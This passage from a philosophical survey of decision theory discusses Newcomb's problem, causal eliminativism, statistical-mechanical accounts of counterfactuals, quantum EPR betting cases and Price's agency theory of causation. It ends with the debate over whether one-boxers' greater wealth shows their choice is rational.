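Both sound right, and they fit the causalist's belief that the agent influences neither the past nor the laws. But together they entail that she would have chosen as she did, so anyone who accepts both must restrict how we may combine counterfactuals. If her choice makes no difference to the past or the laws, it is natural to think it makes none to Q either. On that reading of the bet, B is still better in both columns, and Gallow would need a further reason to reject it.

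Schwarz considers describing the outcomes differently. If D is true and the scientist denies it, we can describe the outcome as just "she is wrong", without adding a past that would make her denial impossible. Williamson and Sandgren report that Schwarz's proposals rely on incomplete or inconsistent outcomes, and that he is uneasy about assigning values to them. An incomplete description is harmless when she bets on the laws, because she only cares whether she is wrong. In Ahmed's bet, however, the outcome "she takes B, Q is true and she wins $10" is also easy to value. The agent needs some reason to ignore it, and the obvious one is that she is certain it will not happen.

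Ahmed concludes, more radically, that an agent should regard her options as belonging to worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. The differences in the past are usually microscopic and unimportant, but in his bet they determine whether she wins or loses a dollar. Ahmed can therefore keep EDT's advice to take A without claiming that she influences the past.

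## Whether deliberation needs causation at all

An evidentialist who follows Ahmed's advice can choose without any view about what she influences, but a causal theorist needs one. The causal theorist therefore has a problem if there is no causation in the world. The view that there is none, called causal eliminativism, goes back to Bertrand Russell's 1913 paper *On the Notion of Cause*.

### Russell's case against causes

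According to the philosopher Antony Eagle, Russell's main target was the law of causality, the principle that every event has a cause sufficient to guarantee it. Physics does not seem to need this principle. Newton's second law relates the force on a particle to its mass and acceleration without specifying that one of these produces another. In classical mechanics, the complete state of the world at one time fixes earlier states as well as later ones. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, calls such laws "laws of association" because they describe only which things go together and how often. Russell thought that these were the only laws, and that nobody could derive causal laws from them.

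The concept of a cause is also problematic. Striking a match guarantees a flame only if the match is dry, there is oxygen, and nothing puts the flame out at once. If a cause must guarantee its effect, all these conditions are part of the cause, and so is the absence of anything that might have interfered. Nothing travels faster than light, so whatever might have affected an event lies in its past light cone, the region of space and time from which light or something slower could have reached it. A cause that guaranteed a flame one second from now would therefore have to include the present state of everything within about 300,000 kilometres.

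Van't Hoff (2022), in *In defense of causal eliminativism*, quotes an example from Hartry Field. Sara aims a hose at a fire while Sam prays for it to go out. Both acts are in the past light cone of the fire's going out. If everything there is equally a cause, Sam's prayer was as much a cause as Sara's hose, and the notion of causation "would lose its whole point". Field thought we need the notion, so he could not accept this. Van't Hoff accepts that only some of the events in the light cone could count as causes and that causes must guarantee their effects, and concludes that there are no causes.

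Even if causes need not guarantee their effects, something must still distinguish effective means, like the hose, from ineffective ones, like the prayer. Opinion is divided on whether physics supplies this distinction. Norton, a philosopher of science, considers the metaphysics of causation at best a form of labelling, which may have practical uses. *Causal Fictionalism* (2024) describes causation as arguably redundant in fundamental physics but apparently indispensable in practice. *Causation in Physics* defends causes on the grounds that experimental physicists' strategies depend on causal control of what they study, an argument that develops an idea of Cartwright's.

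### Effective and ineffective strategies

Cartwright begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that insures college teachers. Its policyholders live longer on average than people insured by commercial companies, but according to the letter, buying a policy would not make her live longer. She also mentions French canal builders who found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading, while burying contaminated blankets did nothing. The builders' beliefs and desires did not determine which strategies worked. But laws of association cannot distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones, since having a TIAA policy is in fact associated with living longer. Cartwright concludes that there must be causal laws as well.

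Van't Hoff gives a version with numbers, in which someone who wants to live to 85 is deciding whether to buy life insurance.

| | Survive to 85 if asthmatic | Survive to 85 if not asthmatic | Share with asthma | Survive to 85 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | 50% | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 85% | 20% | 76% |

The overall figures are 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 for policyholders and 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 85 = 76 for everyone else. Policyholders do worse overall but better in each group, because so many of them have asthma. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Buying a policy doesn't give anyone asthma, and it improves the chances of people with and without asthma, so it is a good strategy despite the overall figures.

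Cartwright's test compares people who are alike in every other causal factor. If K runs over the possible combinations of those factors, S is an effective strategy for a goal G when

Σ P(G | S and K) × P(K) > Σ P(G | K) × P(K).

Suppose half the population holds policies, so half has asthma, and asthma is the only other factor. The left side is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. The right side is the survival rate of the whole population, 0.67, so buying a policy passes the test. Cartwright notes that her formula has the same structure as Skyrms's version of CDT.

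As a case against EDT, the example is no stronger than the smoking lesion. Most people with asthma know that they have it, and EDT would then recommend buying a policy. But Cartwright's argument concerns what makes a strategy effective, whatever the agent knows, and it depends on how one chooses the groups. She illustrates this with the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a larger share of them than of men. Researchers found that the difference mostly disappeared within departments, since women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This seemed to clear the university, because applying to a crowded department is the kind of thing that causes rejection. If the difference had disappeared only when they grouped applicants by skill at roller skating, that would not have cleared the university, because being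 a good skater doesn't cause rejection.

The insurance table illustrates the same point if we change the story behind it. Suppose the groups are people who stop exercising and people who continue, and that buying a policy makes many people stop because they feel safe. Every number in the table could stay the same. But buying a policy would now lower a person's chance of reaching 85 from 76% to 58%, and the better results within each group would be no reason to buy. Cartwright's account of causal laws allows for this because it does not hold fixed any factor that the supposed cause brings about. The same frequencies are therefore compatible with opposite advice, and something other than the frequencies has to determine which advice is right.

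### Counterfactuals in place of causes

The argument seems to leave an eliminativist unable to choose. She thinks all causal claims are false, so she should give them a credence of zero. If the value of an option depends on her credence that it will cause various outcomes, every option is worth nothing to her.

Van't Hoff replies that the standard formula for CDT weights outcomes by credences in counterfactuals, which need not be causal claims. Cases like Hedden's window suggest that an agent should ignore what she would cause when it differs from what would depend on her. An eliminativist can therefore keep the formula and change only its name. In the insurance story, the eliminativist can say that someone with asthma would still have it if they bought a policy, and would have a better chance of reaching 85, and in the altered story, that a buyer might stop exercising.

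Cartwright had already considered counterfactuals and required that the probability that G would result if an agent did S match the probability of G given S when all the other causal factors are held fixed. Van't Hoff therefore has to pick out suitable counterfactuals without appealing to causes. She considers only counterfactuals about what would happen if an agent made some decision, since decision theory needs no others. This lets her set aside Dorothy Edgington's argument that a general theory of counterfactuals, including those about past events, may need causal notions.

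She also has to show that counterfactual dependence is not a kind of causation. One of her arguments uses a case from Ned Hall. A commander orders an enemy pilot to intercept Suzy, who is on a bombing mission. Billy shoots the pilot down, and Suzy bombs her target. Billy would not have attacked without the order, and Suzy would have failed without Billy's attack. If dependence were enough for causation, the order would have caused the attack and the attack would have caused the bombing. If causation is also transitive, meaning that a cause of a cause is always a cause, the order to stop Suzy would have caused the bombing, which is absurd.

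Her other argument does not rely on transitivity. A difference almost anywhere in an event's past light cone could have prevented the event, so the event depends on almost every part of that region. Only some of these conditions are supposed to count as causes, so causation must be more than dependence. But dependence can vary in strength, and an agent needs only that to rank her options. Using the hose makes the fire much more likely to go out, whereas praying makes almost no difference.

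This is a good answer to Cartwright if "cause" means what Russell and van't Hoff take it to mean. But Gallow had argued that CDT never needed token causation, only influence. A relation that holds between a decision and an outcome, varies in strength and ignores backtracking looks very much like influence. Van't Hoff has therefore shown that an agent can do without a demanding concept of causation, but not without the distinction that causal theorists care about.

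Edgington thinks decision theory should become more causal. In Egan's Psychopath Button, the agent's credence that pressing would kill him stays low unless he allows for what pressing would reveal about him. Edgington proposes that he weight each outcome by his credence that the act will cause it, given that he performs it. On this proposal, he should not press the button. Van't Hoff answers with Joyce's account of deliberation, which leads the agent to a point where either option is permissible. This answer will not satisfy people who find pressing plainly irrational. But Edgington's theory has a worse problem, because it gives the agent in Hedden's window case a reason to throw.

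### Why influence seems to run forward

A counterfactual theory recommends two-boxing only if it excludes backtracking, and an eliminativist can't justify excluding it by saying that causes come before their effects. Van't Hoff relies instead on an account that David Albert and Barry Loewer based on statistical physics.

Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same on a large scale. Coffee with milk just poured in has lower entropy than coffee with the milk evenly mixed through it. The entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, even though the underlying laws work equally well in both directions of time. The usual explanation adds the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy.

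The same hypothesis explains why the world contains many records of the past and few of the future. Given only the laws and the present large-scale state of the sand on a beach, a footprint is far more likely to have formed by grains drifting into that shape by chance than by somebody walking there, because a past state of higher entropy could have come about in many more ways. Adding the Past Hypothesis makes the walker more probable. There is no matching hypothesis about the end of the universe, so the sand holds no similar record of who will walk there tomorrow.

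Loewer uses these probabilities to evaluate counterfactuals. If M is the large-scale state of the world when the agent decides, then the chance that B would have if she decided on A is

P(B | A and M and the laws and the Past Hypothesis).

A different decision requires only a tiny difference in her brain. M still includes the same newspapers, photographs and other people's memories, which together with the Past Hypothesis imply almost the same large-scale past. They constrain the future much less, and the tiny difference may determine whether her hand moves and a light comes on. So under this formula, which has no causal terms, the future depends on her decision far more than the past does.

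M includes the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, so once M is fixed, the agent's choice carries no further information about them, and she should take both boxes. Van't Hoff's one change is to use imaging, as Sobel and Joyce did. Imaging redistributes probability among worlds according to their similarity. She uses it because she needs credences in plain counterfactuals, not in counterfactuals about chances, and Lewis had proved that the probability of a conditional cannot in general equal a conditional probability.

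Loewer's formula keeps the laws the same, so in a deterministic world a different decision requires a slightly different microscopic past, as it does on the different-past account of counterfactuals. An agent thus has something like influence over the distant past. This is usually useless to her, since she can't tell what difference she would make, but in Ahmed's bet on the past it gives her a reason to take bet A.

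The reliance on large-scale facts also has an odd result. Suppose Newcomb's predictor stores its forecast in the state of a single atom, and a machine will read the atom and fill the opaque box only after the agent has chosen. The forecast is not part of M, but her decision is still evidence of it. By the formula, the million therefore depends on her choice, and she should take one box. If the predictor had written the forecast on paper, the formula would imply that she should take both. No two-boxer would think that the size of the record matters. Van't Hoff might avoid this result by counting worlds as similar only if the atom is in the same state, but she leaves the measure of similarity unspecified, and she would need a reason for including the atom's state that doesn't appeal to causes.

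The account doesn't presuppose a direction of time, because "the past" can mean the direction in which entropy was low. But it assumes part of what a causal theorist has to defend, since it treats a decision as a small event in the agent's brain and holds fixed the large-scale state of everything else, including a box she can't see into. An evidentialist will ask why the agent should choose by probabilities that assume facts she doesn't know. Van't Hoff answers only that counterfactuals tied to an important physical regularity could plausibly matter to rational decision. Statistical physics may explain why one set of counterfactuals treats past and future differently, but a causal theorist needs a separate argument for using that set in deliberation.

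### Bets on entangled particles

In most Newcomb problems, everyone agrees on what the act influences, but in some quantum experiments physicists disagree about what influences what. When two particles are entangled, measurements on them give correlated results however far apart they are. In 1964 John Bell proved that if no influence passes between the measurements, and if the particles' properties are independent of which measurements people choose, then some of these correlations are too strong to come from properties the particles carried all along. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the correlations.

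Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, turns them into a game. Alice is in Amsterdam with a long row of boxes, and Charlie is in Brisbane with a matching row. Each box has a red and a green button, and pressing one releases a marble of that colour, marked 1 or −1. Alice presses whichever buttons she likes, while Charlie presses buttons at random at the same moments. For each matching pair of boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He then computes

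F = RR + RG + GR − GG,

where RR is the average product over the pairs for which both pressed red, RG the average when Alice pressed red and Charlie green, and so on. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She may instead decline to play and take $1,000. Almost everyone who plays wins the million.

Suppose that the marbles are already in the boxes with their numbers on them. Let Alice's red and green marbles in one box be marked a and a′, and Charlie's b and b′. For that pair, F would be

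a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so F is 2 or −2 and its average cannot exceed 2. The host says players do better because the boxes predicted which buttons they would press. Alice's choice of button does not change the numbers, so according to CDT she should ignore this correlation, expect F to be at most 2, and take the $1,000.

Entangled particles can serve as the boxes, and two kinds of measurement as the buttons. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2, about 2.828. Whether Alice should play under CDT then depends on what explains the correlations.

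| Explanation | CDT's advice, according to Cavalcanti |
|---|---|
| None: the correlations involve no causation | Decline |
| An influence passes between the distant particles | Play |
| Earlier conditions affect both the particles and the choice of measurement (superdeterminism) | Decline |
| The choice of measurement influences the particles' earlier state (retrocausality) | Play |

No experiment has settled which explanation is right. Cavalcanti argues that an agent should therefore give some credence ε to the explanations under which CDT says to decline the bet. Averaging over all the explanations, the agent should then expect F to be at most 2ε + 2.828(1 − ε), and the host can always set the winning score above that. Cavalcanti concludes that either CDT is wrong or it makes rational bets depend on which of several empirically equivalent explanations an agent believes.

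The averaging is a mistake, because Alice's prize depends on F itself, not on her average expectation of it. If ε is 0.05, she gives probability 0.95 to F being about 2.828, so playing is worth $950,000 under CDT and she should play. But the conflict returns if she is offered $960,000 to decline. Under CDT she should take it, although quantum mechanics makes winning a million practically certain if she plays. Because ε is small, she gives up only a small sum.

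Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, argue that CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics under three of eight hypotheses about EPR experiments. They think that any credence above zero in one of these is a strong reason to reject CDT. They exempt the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe.

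*Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* (Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, 2017) describes two devices that each have three settings and show "yes" or "no". On the same setting they always agree, and on different settings they agree 25% of the time. In one bet, the agent puts both on the same setting and gains 1 − z if they agree or loses z if they don't. She is certain to win, so EDT recommends the bet whenever z is below 1. Ahmed and Caulton claim that a causalist can't rule out disagreement from the statistics alone. If the causalist's credence in agreement were 0.9 and z were 0.95, the bet's expected value under CDT would be −0.05 and she would decline.

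In a second bet, which Schwarz discusses in the version from Ahmed's book, the two devices have different settings. A winning bet pays $1 on different readings and $2 on the same reading, so by the quantum statistics the bets are worth $0.75 and $0.50. Ahmed argues that because the devices are causally isolated, CDT must treat the chance of each reading as independent of the other. Independent devices could always agree on matching settings only if both carried the same fixed answer for each setting. With three settings and two possible answers, at least two settings must have the same answer, so the devices would agree at least a third of the time on average across the three pairs of different settings. A bet on the same reading would then be worth at least $0.67 on average and a bet on different readings at most $0.67, so CDT would no longer favour the better bet.

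Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper reject the independence step. Harper had developed CDT with Gibbard. Some of the hypotheses say that the distant readings are correlated without a cause, so a causalist who accepts one of them would contradict it by treating the readings as independent. If she did treat them as independent, EDT would also lead her to the bad bets. Koberinski and colleagues think she should instead use the chances that the experiments support, whether or not the underlying correlations are causal. Ahmed and Caulton had suggested that the relevant chances might vary from run to run, but averaging them still gives too much agreement unless the chances vary with the settings.

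This seems right about the second bet. The agent's choice of bet influences neither reading, so under CDT she can use her ordinary credences about both. She can also believe that the readings are correlated, even if neither influences the other.

The reply works less well for superdeterminism, where the agent's own choice of measurement is correlated with the particles' earlier state. Cavalcanti notes that this hypothesis has very little support because it needs a conspiracy of correlations, but under it the marble game is a true Newcomb problem, because Alice's choice of buttons is evidence about the marbles but has no influence on them. Suppose she is certain of superdeterminism and can let a machine press the buttons for her. The machine's presses are also correlated with the marbles, but they do not depend on what she decides, so under CDT she can rely on the correlation and expect the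 million. If she had to press the buttons herself, playing would be worth nothing under CDT, so she should pay up to $999,000 for the machine, although she knows that people who press the buttons themselves almost always win.

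## Whether causation is defined by what agents can do

All the arguments so far have been about whether an agent should be guided by causal facts, which they treat as settled before anyone deliberates. Huw Price thinks the order may be the reverse, and that people may call one thing a cause of another because doing the first is a sensible way to get the second.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, compare the issue to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. They use "objectivism" about causation for the view that a causal link between A and B makes it rational to do A for the sake of B, and "subjectivism" for the view that the link exists because doing A for the sake of B is rational. CDT's defenders usually assume objectivism.

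### From Ramsey to Menzies and Price

The second answer goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*, in which he treated laws of nature as rules for forming expectations. He distinguished the past from the future by saying that we can know about the past without knowing what we now intend to do. A gardener who is still deciding whether to water her lawn can find out whether it rained yesterday, but not whether the lawn will be wet tonight, because that depends partly on her decision.

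Ramsey called an agent's present action "the only ultimate contingency". Price takes this to mean that someone who is deliberating treats her act as if nothing had caused it. For her, the act is then evidence only of its effects.

Price and Peter Menzies turned this thought into a theory of causation in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). On their definition, A causes B if a free agent could use A as an effective means of bringing about B. A falling barometer reading, for example, is a sign of a storm but does not cause it, because nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. They called this the agency theory and credited earlier versions to R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright.

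The title of Menzies and Price's paper refers to a familiar account of colour, on which an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. They define causes by what agents can achieve, just as that account defines colours by what observers see.

If "effective" meant "likely to cause the result", the definition would be circular. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, instead explains "effective" using conditional credences. On his account, B depends causally on A just in case an expert who cared about B and was deciding whether to do A would have a different credence in B given A than in B alone. Causal beliefs then summarise expert advice about the credences that EDT needs.

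### One box as a means to the million

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's boxes has a credence of 0.99 that the opaque box contains the million given that she takes only that box, and 0.01 given that she takes both, and that an expert in her position would agree. Under Price's definition, the contents of the opaque box depend causally on her choice. CDT therefore can't hold the contents fixed, so it values the two options as EDT does and also recommends taking one box.

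The same reasoning might seem to imply that smoking causes the lesion. Price avoids this conclusion by asking what would happen if a lottery assigned people to smoke or refrain. The lesion would then be equally common in both groups. He argues that a deliberating agent should think of her act in the same way, because her decision overrides any forecast of it. In a phrase he takes from Wlodek Rabinowicz, "deliberation crowds out prediction". She should therefore ignore any correlation that the lottery would remove, which means she should smoke.

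If a lottery assigns people in Newcomb's problem to take one box or both, the results depend on how the predictor works. If the predictor is a seer who foresees even the lottery, people assigned to one box will usually find the million, and Price recommends one-boxing. A predictor who relies on psychology or birthplace can't foresee the lottery, so the million would be there equally often for both groups. Price accepts that the agent should then take both boxes. His reconciliation of CDT and EDT therefore recommends one-boxing less often than it first appears, and perhaps never with a predictor that anyone could build.

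Many evidentialists would reject this restriction. If a psychologist has been right about 90% of the people who deliberated, someone who is deliberating seems to have good evidence about her own box, whatever would have happened in a lottery. Price's test also has no definite result for Carlsmith's two programs until we specify which lottery to imagine. If a coin toss chose for only one program, their choices would stop matching, but if the same toss chose for both, they would still match.

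### Acting for the sake of the past

When Price recommends one-boxing, he commits himself to saying that the agent's choice influences an earlier prediction. In "Bringing About the Past" (1964), the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett considered whether such influence makes sense. He imagined a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is already over for the last two.

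One objection is that these last dances are pointless, because if the men were brave, the chief need not dance, and if they were not, dancing won't help. Dummett answered that this reasoning would also make it pointless to take shelter in an air raid, since a person will either be killed or not. The student who decided not to study for his exam made the same mistake.

A more serious objection is that someone could test the chief. Suppose a messenger arrives early with news that the men were cowards, and a sceptic asks the chief to dance anyway. If he dances, dancing does not guarantee bravery. If he tries and his legs will not move, dancing is not always in his power. This is a form of the bilking argument, so called because the idea is to cheat the supposed effect of its cause.

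Dummett concluded that the chief can't believe all of the following:

- His dancing goes reliably with the men's bravery.
- He is free to dance or not.
- He can find out whether they were brave without considering what he intends to do.

The chief can keep the first two beliefs if he gives up the third. So it can make sense to act for the sake of a past event, but only if the agent thinks she can't know, before she decides what to do, whether the event happened. Price points out that the same condition applies to acts that aim at the future, but we hardly notice it there because we rarely expect to know the results of our acts in advance. By Ramsey's standard, the men's bravery would be like something in the chief's future.

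It is doubtful whether Newcomb's problem meets this condition. The million is already in the box or not, and only the rules stop the agent from looking. If she could look first, she could take both boxes on seeing the million and one box on seeing nothing, proving the predictor wrong each time. Under Price's strict statement of the condition, a free agent can't take her act to be correlated with anything she might "in principle" know beforehand, and a closed lid does not seem to make the box's contents unknowable in principle. Price also admits that with two transparent boxes, it is unclear whether an agent could believe in the correlation and still think she had a choice.

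A causalist will find it odd that the agent's influence over the money ends when someone lifts a lid. Price can answer that, on his view, influence depends partly on what the agent is in a position to know. But anyone who thinks that causation is independent of agents will see this as a reason to reject his view.

Dummett had described a simpler case in 1954. A man notices that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!" Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence each time he says it, which turns the story into a Newcomb problem. Whether or not a given envelope contains a bill, the man is tuppence better off if he keeps quiet.

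In 1954 Dummett called this only "quasi-causal", because he thought a cause must begin a process that leads to its effect. Leslie later used the same term for the link between duplicates. By 1964 Dummett was writing of backward causation, but his practical advice had not changed. He later said that someone who asks whether an act makes sense is not asking how we use the word "cause".

### Evidence about a fair coin

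Price supports his view by comparing causation with chance. Lewis proposed that an agent's credence in an event should match what she takes its chance to be, a rule he called the Principal Principle. He allowed exceptions when she has "inadmissible" evidence, such as a crystal ball that shows how a coin will land. If the ball shows tails, she would be foolish to accept an even bet on heads just because the coin is fair.

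Price argues that this exception fits badly with Lewis's causal decision theory. An agent can bet on a fair coin at no cost, or decline.

| | The coin lands heads | The coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

If she goes by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. But a reliable informant with a crystal ball tells her that the coin lands tails 99% of the times she bets. Betting on heads is then worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis's exception seems to favour tails.

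But the information only concerns what happens if she bets. Lewis's formula uses her unconditional credence in tails, which Price assumes must be 0.5, so CDT recommends heads. If she had no option to decline, the informant's 99% would be unconditional, and CDT would recommend tails. It would be strange if the option to refuse free money made this difference. Lewis knew that crystal balls caused trouble for CDT, but he set such cases aside and said he had "no firm views" about them.

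The conflict is weaker than Price suggests, because the agent's unconditional credence in tails depends on how likely she thinks she is to bet. If her credence that she will bet is b, and the coin is even when she declines, her credence in tails is

0.99b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.49b.

Betting on tails is better when this is above 2/3, which requires b to be above about 0.34. The bet is free, so she should be almost sure she will take it, and CDT then recommends tails as well. Price could object that a deliberating agent has no credences about her own acts, but a causalist need not agree.

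Price also gives a version with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight. According to the informant, the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. CDT recommends taking both. Lewis could consistently accept this and still trust crystal balls, since he could say that an agent should use all her evidence about the coin except the evidence her own choice would add.

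So Price has not shown that Lewis contradicts himself, but the comparison with chance suggests how to understand the dispute about causation. Ned Hall proposed treating chance as an expert who takes all the evidence into account. If a crystal ball shows that a coin will land tails, Hall would say that the chance of tails is no longer 0.5. Lewis would say that the chance is still 0.5 and that the agent should ignore that chance. They use the word "chance" differently but would place the same bets.

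Price thinks we have the same options with causation. We can keep the ordinary notion of a cause and admit that CDT gives bad advice in strange cases such as Newcomb's problem. Or we can keep CDT and say that in those cases the choice causes the prediction. The agent takes one box either way. Price rejects combining the ordinary notion with the claim that CDT is always right. To him, a two-boxer who does this resembles someone who sees tails in the crystal ball but still bets on heads because the coin is fair.

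The comparison is unfair to two-boxers in one respect. The person who bets on heads ignores information about how the coin will land, but a two-boxer can use everything she knows to judge whether the box is full and still argue that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

### A dilemma for causalists

Price and Liu argue that anyone who takes causation to be objective faces a dilemma. Suppose a causalist and a follower of Dummett disagree about whether a man can prevent his envelopes from containing bills by saying "Click!" CDT can't advise the man until they settle this.

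The causalist might appeal to a test for causation that doesn't mention rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. She then has to explain why a rational agent should respect this rule even when saying "Click!" seems to work. Or she might say that a cause is whatever it is rational to use as a means. But then she has to decide whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can know whether it is a cause, so CDT can't help her decide.

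Cartwright's distinction between effective and ineffective strategies does not help the causalist here, because she and her opponent disagree about whether saying "Click!" is effective. Counterfactuals don't help much either. She says that if the man had kept quiet, there would still have been no bill, and her opponent says there would have been one. She can call her opponent's claim a backtracking counterfactual, but Price and Liu answer that it backtracks only in time. The dispute is about whether it also runs against the direction of causation.

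The demand for an explanation is fair, and Lewis himself thought the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". But an evidentialist may have no deeper justification to give for acting on her conditional credences. She can point to the money one-boxers win, though two-boxers deny that this shows one-boxing is rational.

A causalist can define causes as rational means and still take both boxes. She can deny that taking one box is a rational means to the million, and conclude that it does not cause the million. Price and Liu say that the only account of rationality left to her would "presumably" be the evidentialist's, since one stated in causal terms would be circular. They may be right, but this is a further claim about rationality, and two-boxers have always denied it. The agency theory can make CDT and EDT agree, but to show that they agree on one-boxing, Price has to explain "effective means" in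 terms of conditional credences, and a two-boxer can reject that step.

### Objections to the agency theory

The agency theory also faces objections unrelated to Newcomb's problem. The most common is that it is circular, because bringing something about is a way of causing it. Menzies and Price answered by comparing "bringing about" with "looks red". A child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. Similarly, everyone knows from an early age what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another, and can learn the idea of bringing something about from that experience.

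In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) now prefers to explain why creatures like us came to think in causal terms, rather than to analyse causation itself. Our ancestors had to be agents to acquire the concept of causation, but they did not need a concept of agency first, so the account is no longer circular. However, it doesn't help anyone make a decision, because a history of the concept can't be used to work out whether the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's choice.

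Another objection is that many causes are beyond anyone's control. Nobody can move a continental plate, yet the movement of plates causes earthquakes. Menzies and Price replied that such cases resemble ones people can manipulate, and that we can describe the resemblance without mentioning causes. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, doubted this in *Making Things Happen* (2003). A seismologist's small model may look like the real plates but leave out processes that matter only on a large scale. Woodward argued that to know the model is good, we have to know that the same causes operate in the model and the plates.

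Price replies that every theory has to extend causal claims to places where nobody can intervene, such as the inside of the sun, and that the agency theory can use whatever principles Woodward uses. He also thinks these extensions can fail. He imagines a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes, where clocks that came through one run in the opposite direction of time from clocks that came through the other. Our route would determine which events there we could use to affect which others, and Price doubts there would be any further fact about which way causation runs in that region.

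Critics also complain that the theory makes causation depend on human beings, which would mean there were no causes before people existed. The comparison with colour answers this well. Sunsets were red before anyone saw them, because we apply our own standard of redness when we describe the distant past. We can apply our own standard of causation in the same way.

Price nevertheless thinks that the standard depends on our situation more than he and Menzies first allowed. If there were agents in a part of the universe where entropy increased toward what we call the past, they would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects. He compares "cause" to "foreigner". People on each side of a border correctly apply the word to those on the other side. Foreigners are real, but being foreign is less objective than it may seem to someone who has never travelled.

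*Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) argues that the agency theory also has trouble with token causation. In Hedden's window case, for example, the agent's throw would cause the window to break but would not be an effective means of getting it broken. This counts against the theory as an account of everything people call causation, but it matters less for decision theory, since CDT needs only influence.

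### Manipulation without agents

Woodward agrees that causation is closely connected with manipulation. He thinks people developed the concept because they needed to distinguish mere correlations from relationships they could use to change things. But he holds that these relationships would exist without people, and he finds it "bizarre and magical" to think our abilities or interests create them. His account therefore replaces the free agent with interventions like those in causal graphs, which set one variable and can affect a second only through the first. Human acts are often interventions, but some free acts are not, and some natural events are.

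In his example of a free act that is not an intervention, an experimenter gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because they believe in it. The experimenter acts freely and recovery is correlated with swallowing the drug, so a simple agency theory wrongly implies that the drug cures them. On Woodward's account, giving the drug is not an intervention on whether patients swallow it, because it also affects recovery by another route, through their beliefs.

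Price accepts this correction. He thinks an agency theorist can treat the sense of having brought something about as reliable but open to revision, just as people learn not to trust how a tie's colour looks under unusual lighting. But he denies that interventions are independent of our point of view, since agents oriented the opposite way in time would pick out different ones. Woodward also allows a little subjectivity. For example, we do not blame a patient's death on a stranger in a distant city who could have brought antibiotics, because we do not consider the stranger bringing them a serious possibility.

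The two accounts should usually agree about Newcomb's problem, because assigning people to one box or two by lottery is very nearly an intervention on their choice. If the predictor relies on psychology, the lottery breaks the link between choice and prediction, and both accounts imply that the choice does not influence what is in the box.

Price and Woodward could disagree about a seer who foresees the lottery. For Price, it is enough that people assigned to one box usually find the million. Woodward's account also requires us to know whether the lottery affects the prediction only through the choice, or by a separate route, as the experimenter's act affects recovery. If the seer foresees the draw and not what people then do, the lottery is not an intervention on the choice. To find out what the seer foresees, we would need to know some of the causal facts already, and Price and Liu would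 say that these are the facts in dispute.

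## Whether the richer agent is the more rational one

Philosophers disagree about what the agent in Newcomb's problem influences, but they agree that one-boxers usually leave much richer than two-boxers. Many one-boxers think this settles which choice is rational. They argue that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers wouldn't end up poorer.

### The argument from wealth

The taunt is short for an argument with two premises:

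1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT foreseeably end up richer, on average, than people who follow CDT.
2. If people who follow one theory foreseeably end up poorer than people who follow another, and both groups want only money, the first theory is defective.

If both are true, CDT is defective. Both sides accept the first premise, because it follows from the description of the predictor. The second is harder to defend. Defending it by saying that a rational choice is one with the highest expected return assumes that EDT is right, because, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, an option's expected return is just the value EDT gives it. Wells thinks one-boxers should instead argue that the rationality of one-boxing best explains why one-boxers are richer.

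Gibbard and Harper argued instead that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrational behaviour she predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), but preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in the box before anyone chooses. Two-boxers did not turn down a million dollars, because there was no million for them to take when they chose.

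Lewis did not expect this to persuade one-boxers. He asked whether they must at least admit that, whatever rationality is, a predictor could make irrational people rich, and concluded that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT.

- If EDT condemns one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
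- If EDT condemns two-boxing, then two-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends that.
- If EDT condemns neither because the two are tied, the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so they are not tied.

The announcement contradicts itself in every case. An agent who knows the predictor's policy can't expect a choice to bring riches and also find it irrational by EDT's standards. So one-boxers can consistently deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, and two-boxers can consistently say that it does. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from wealth leads to deadlock.

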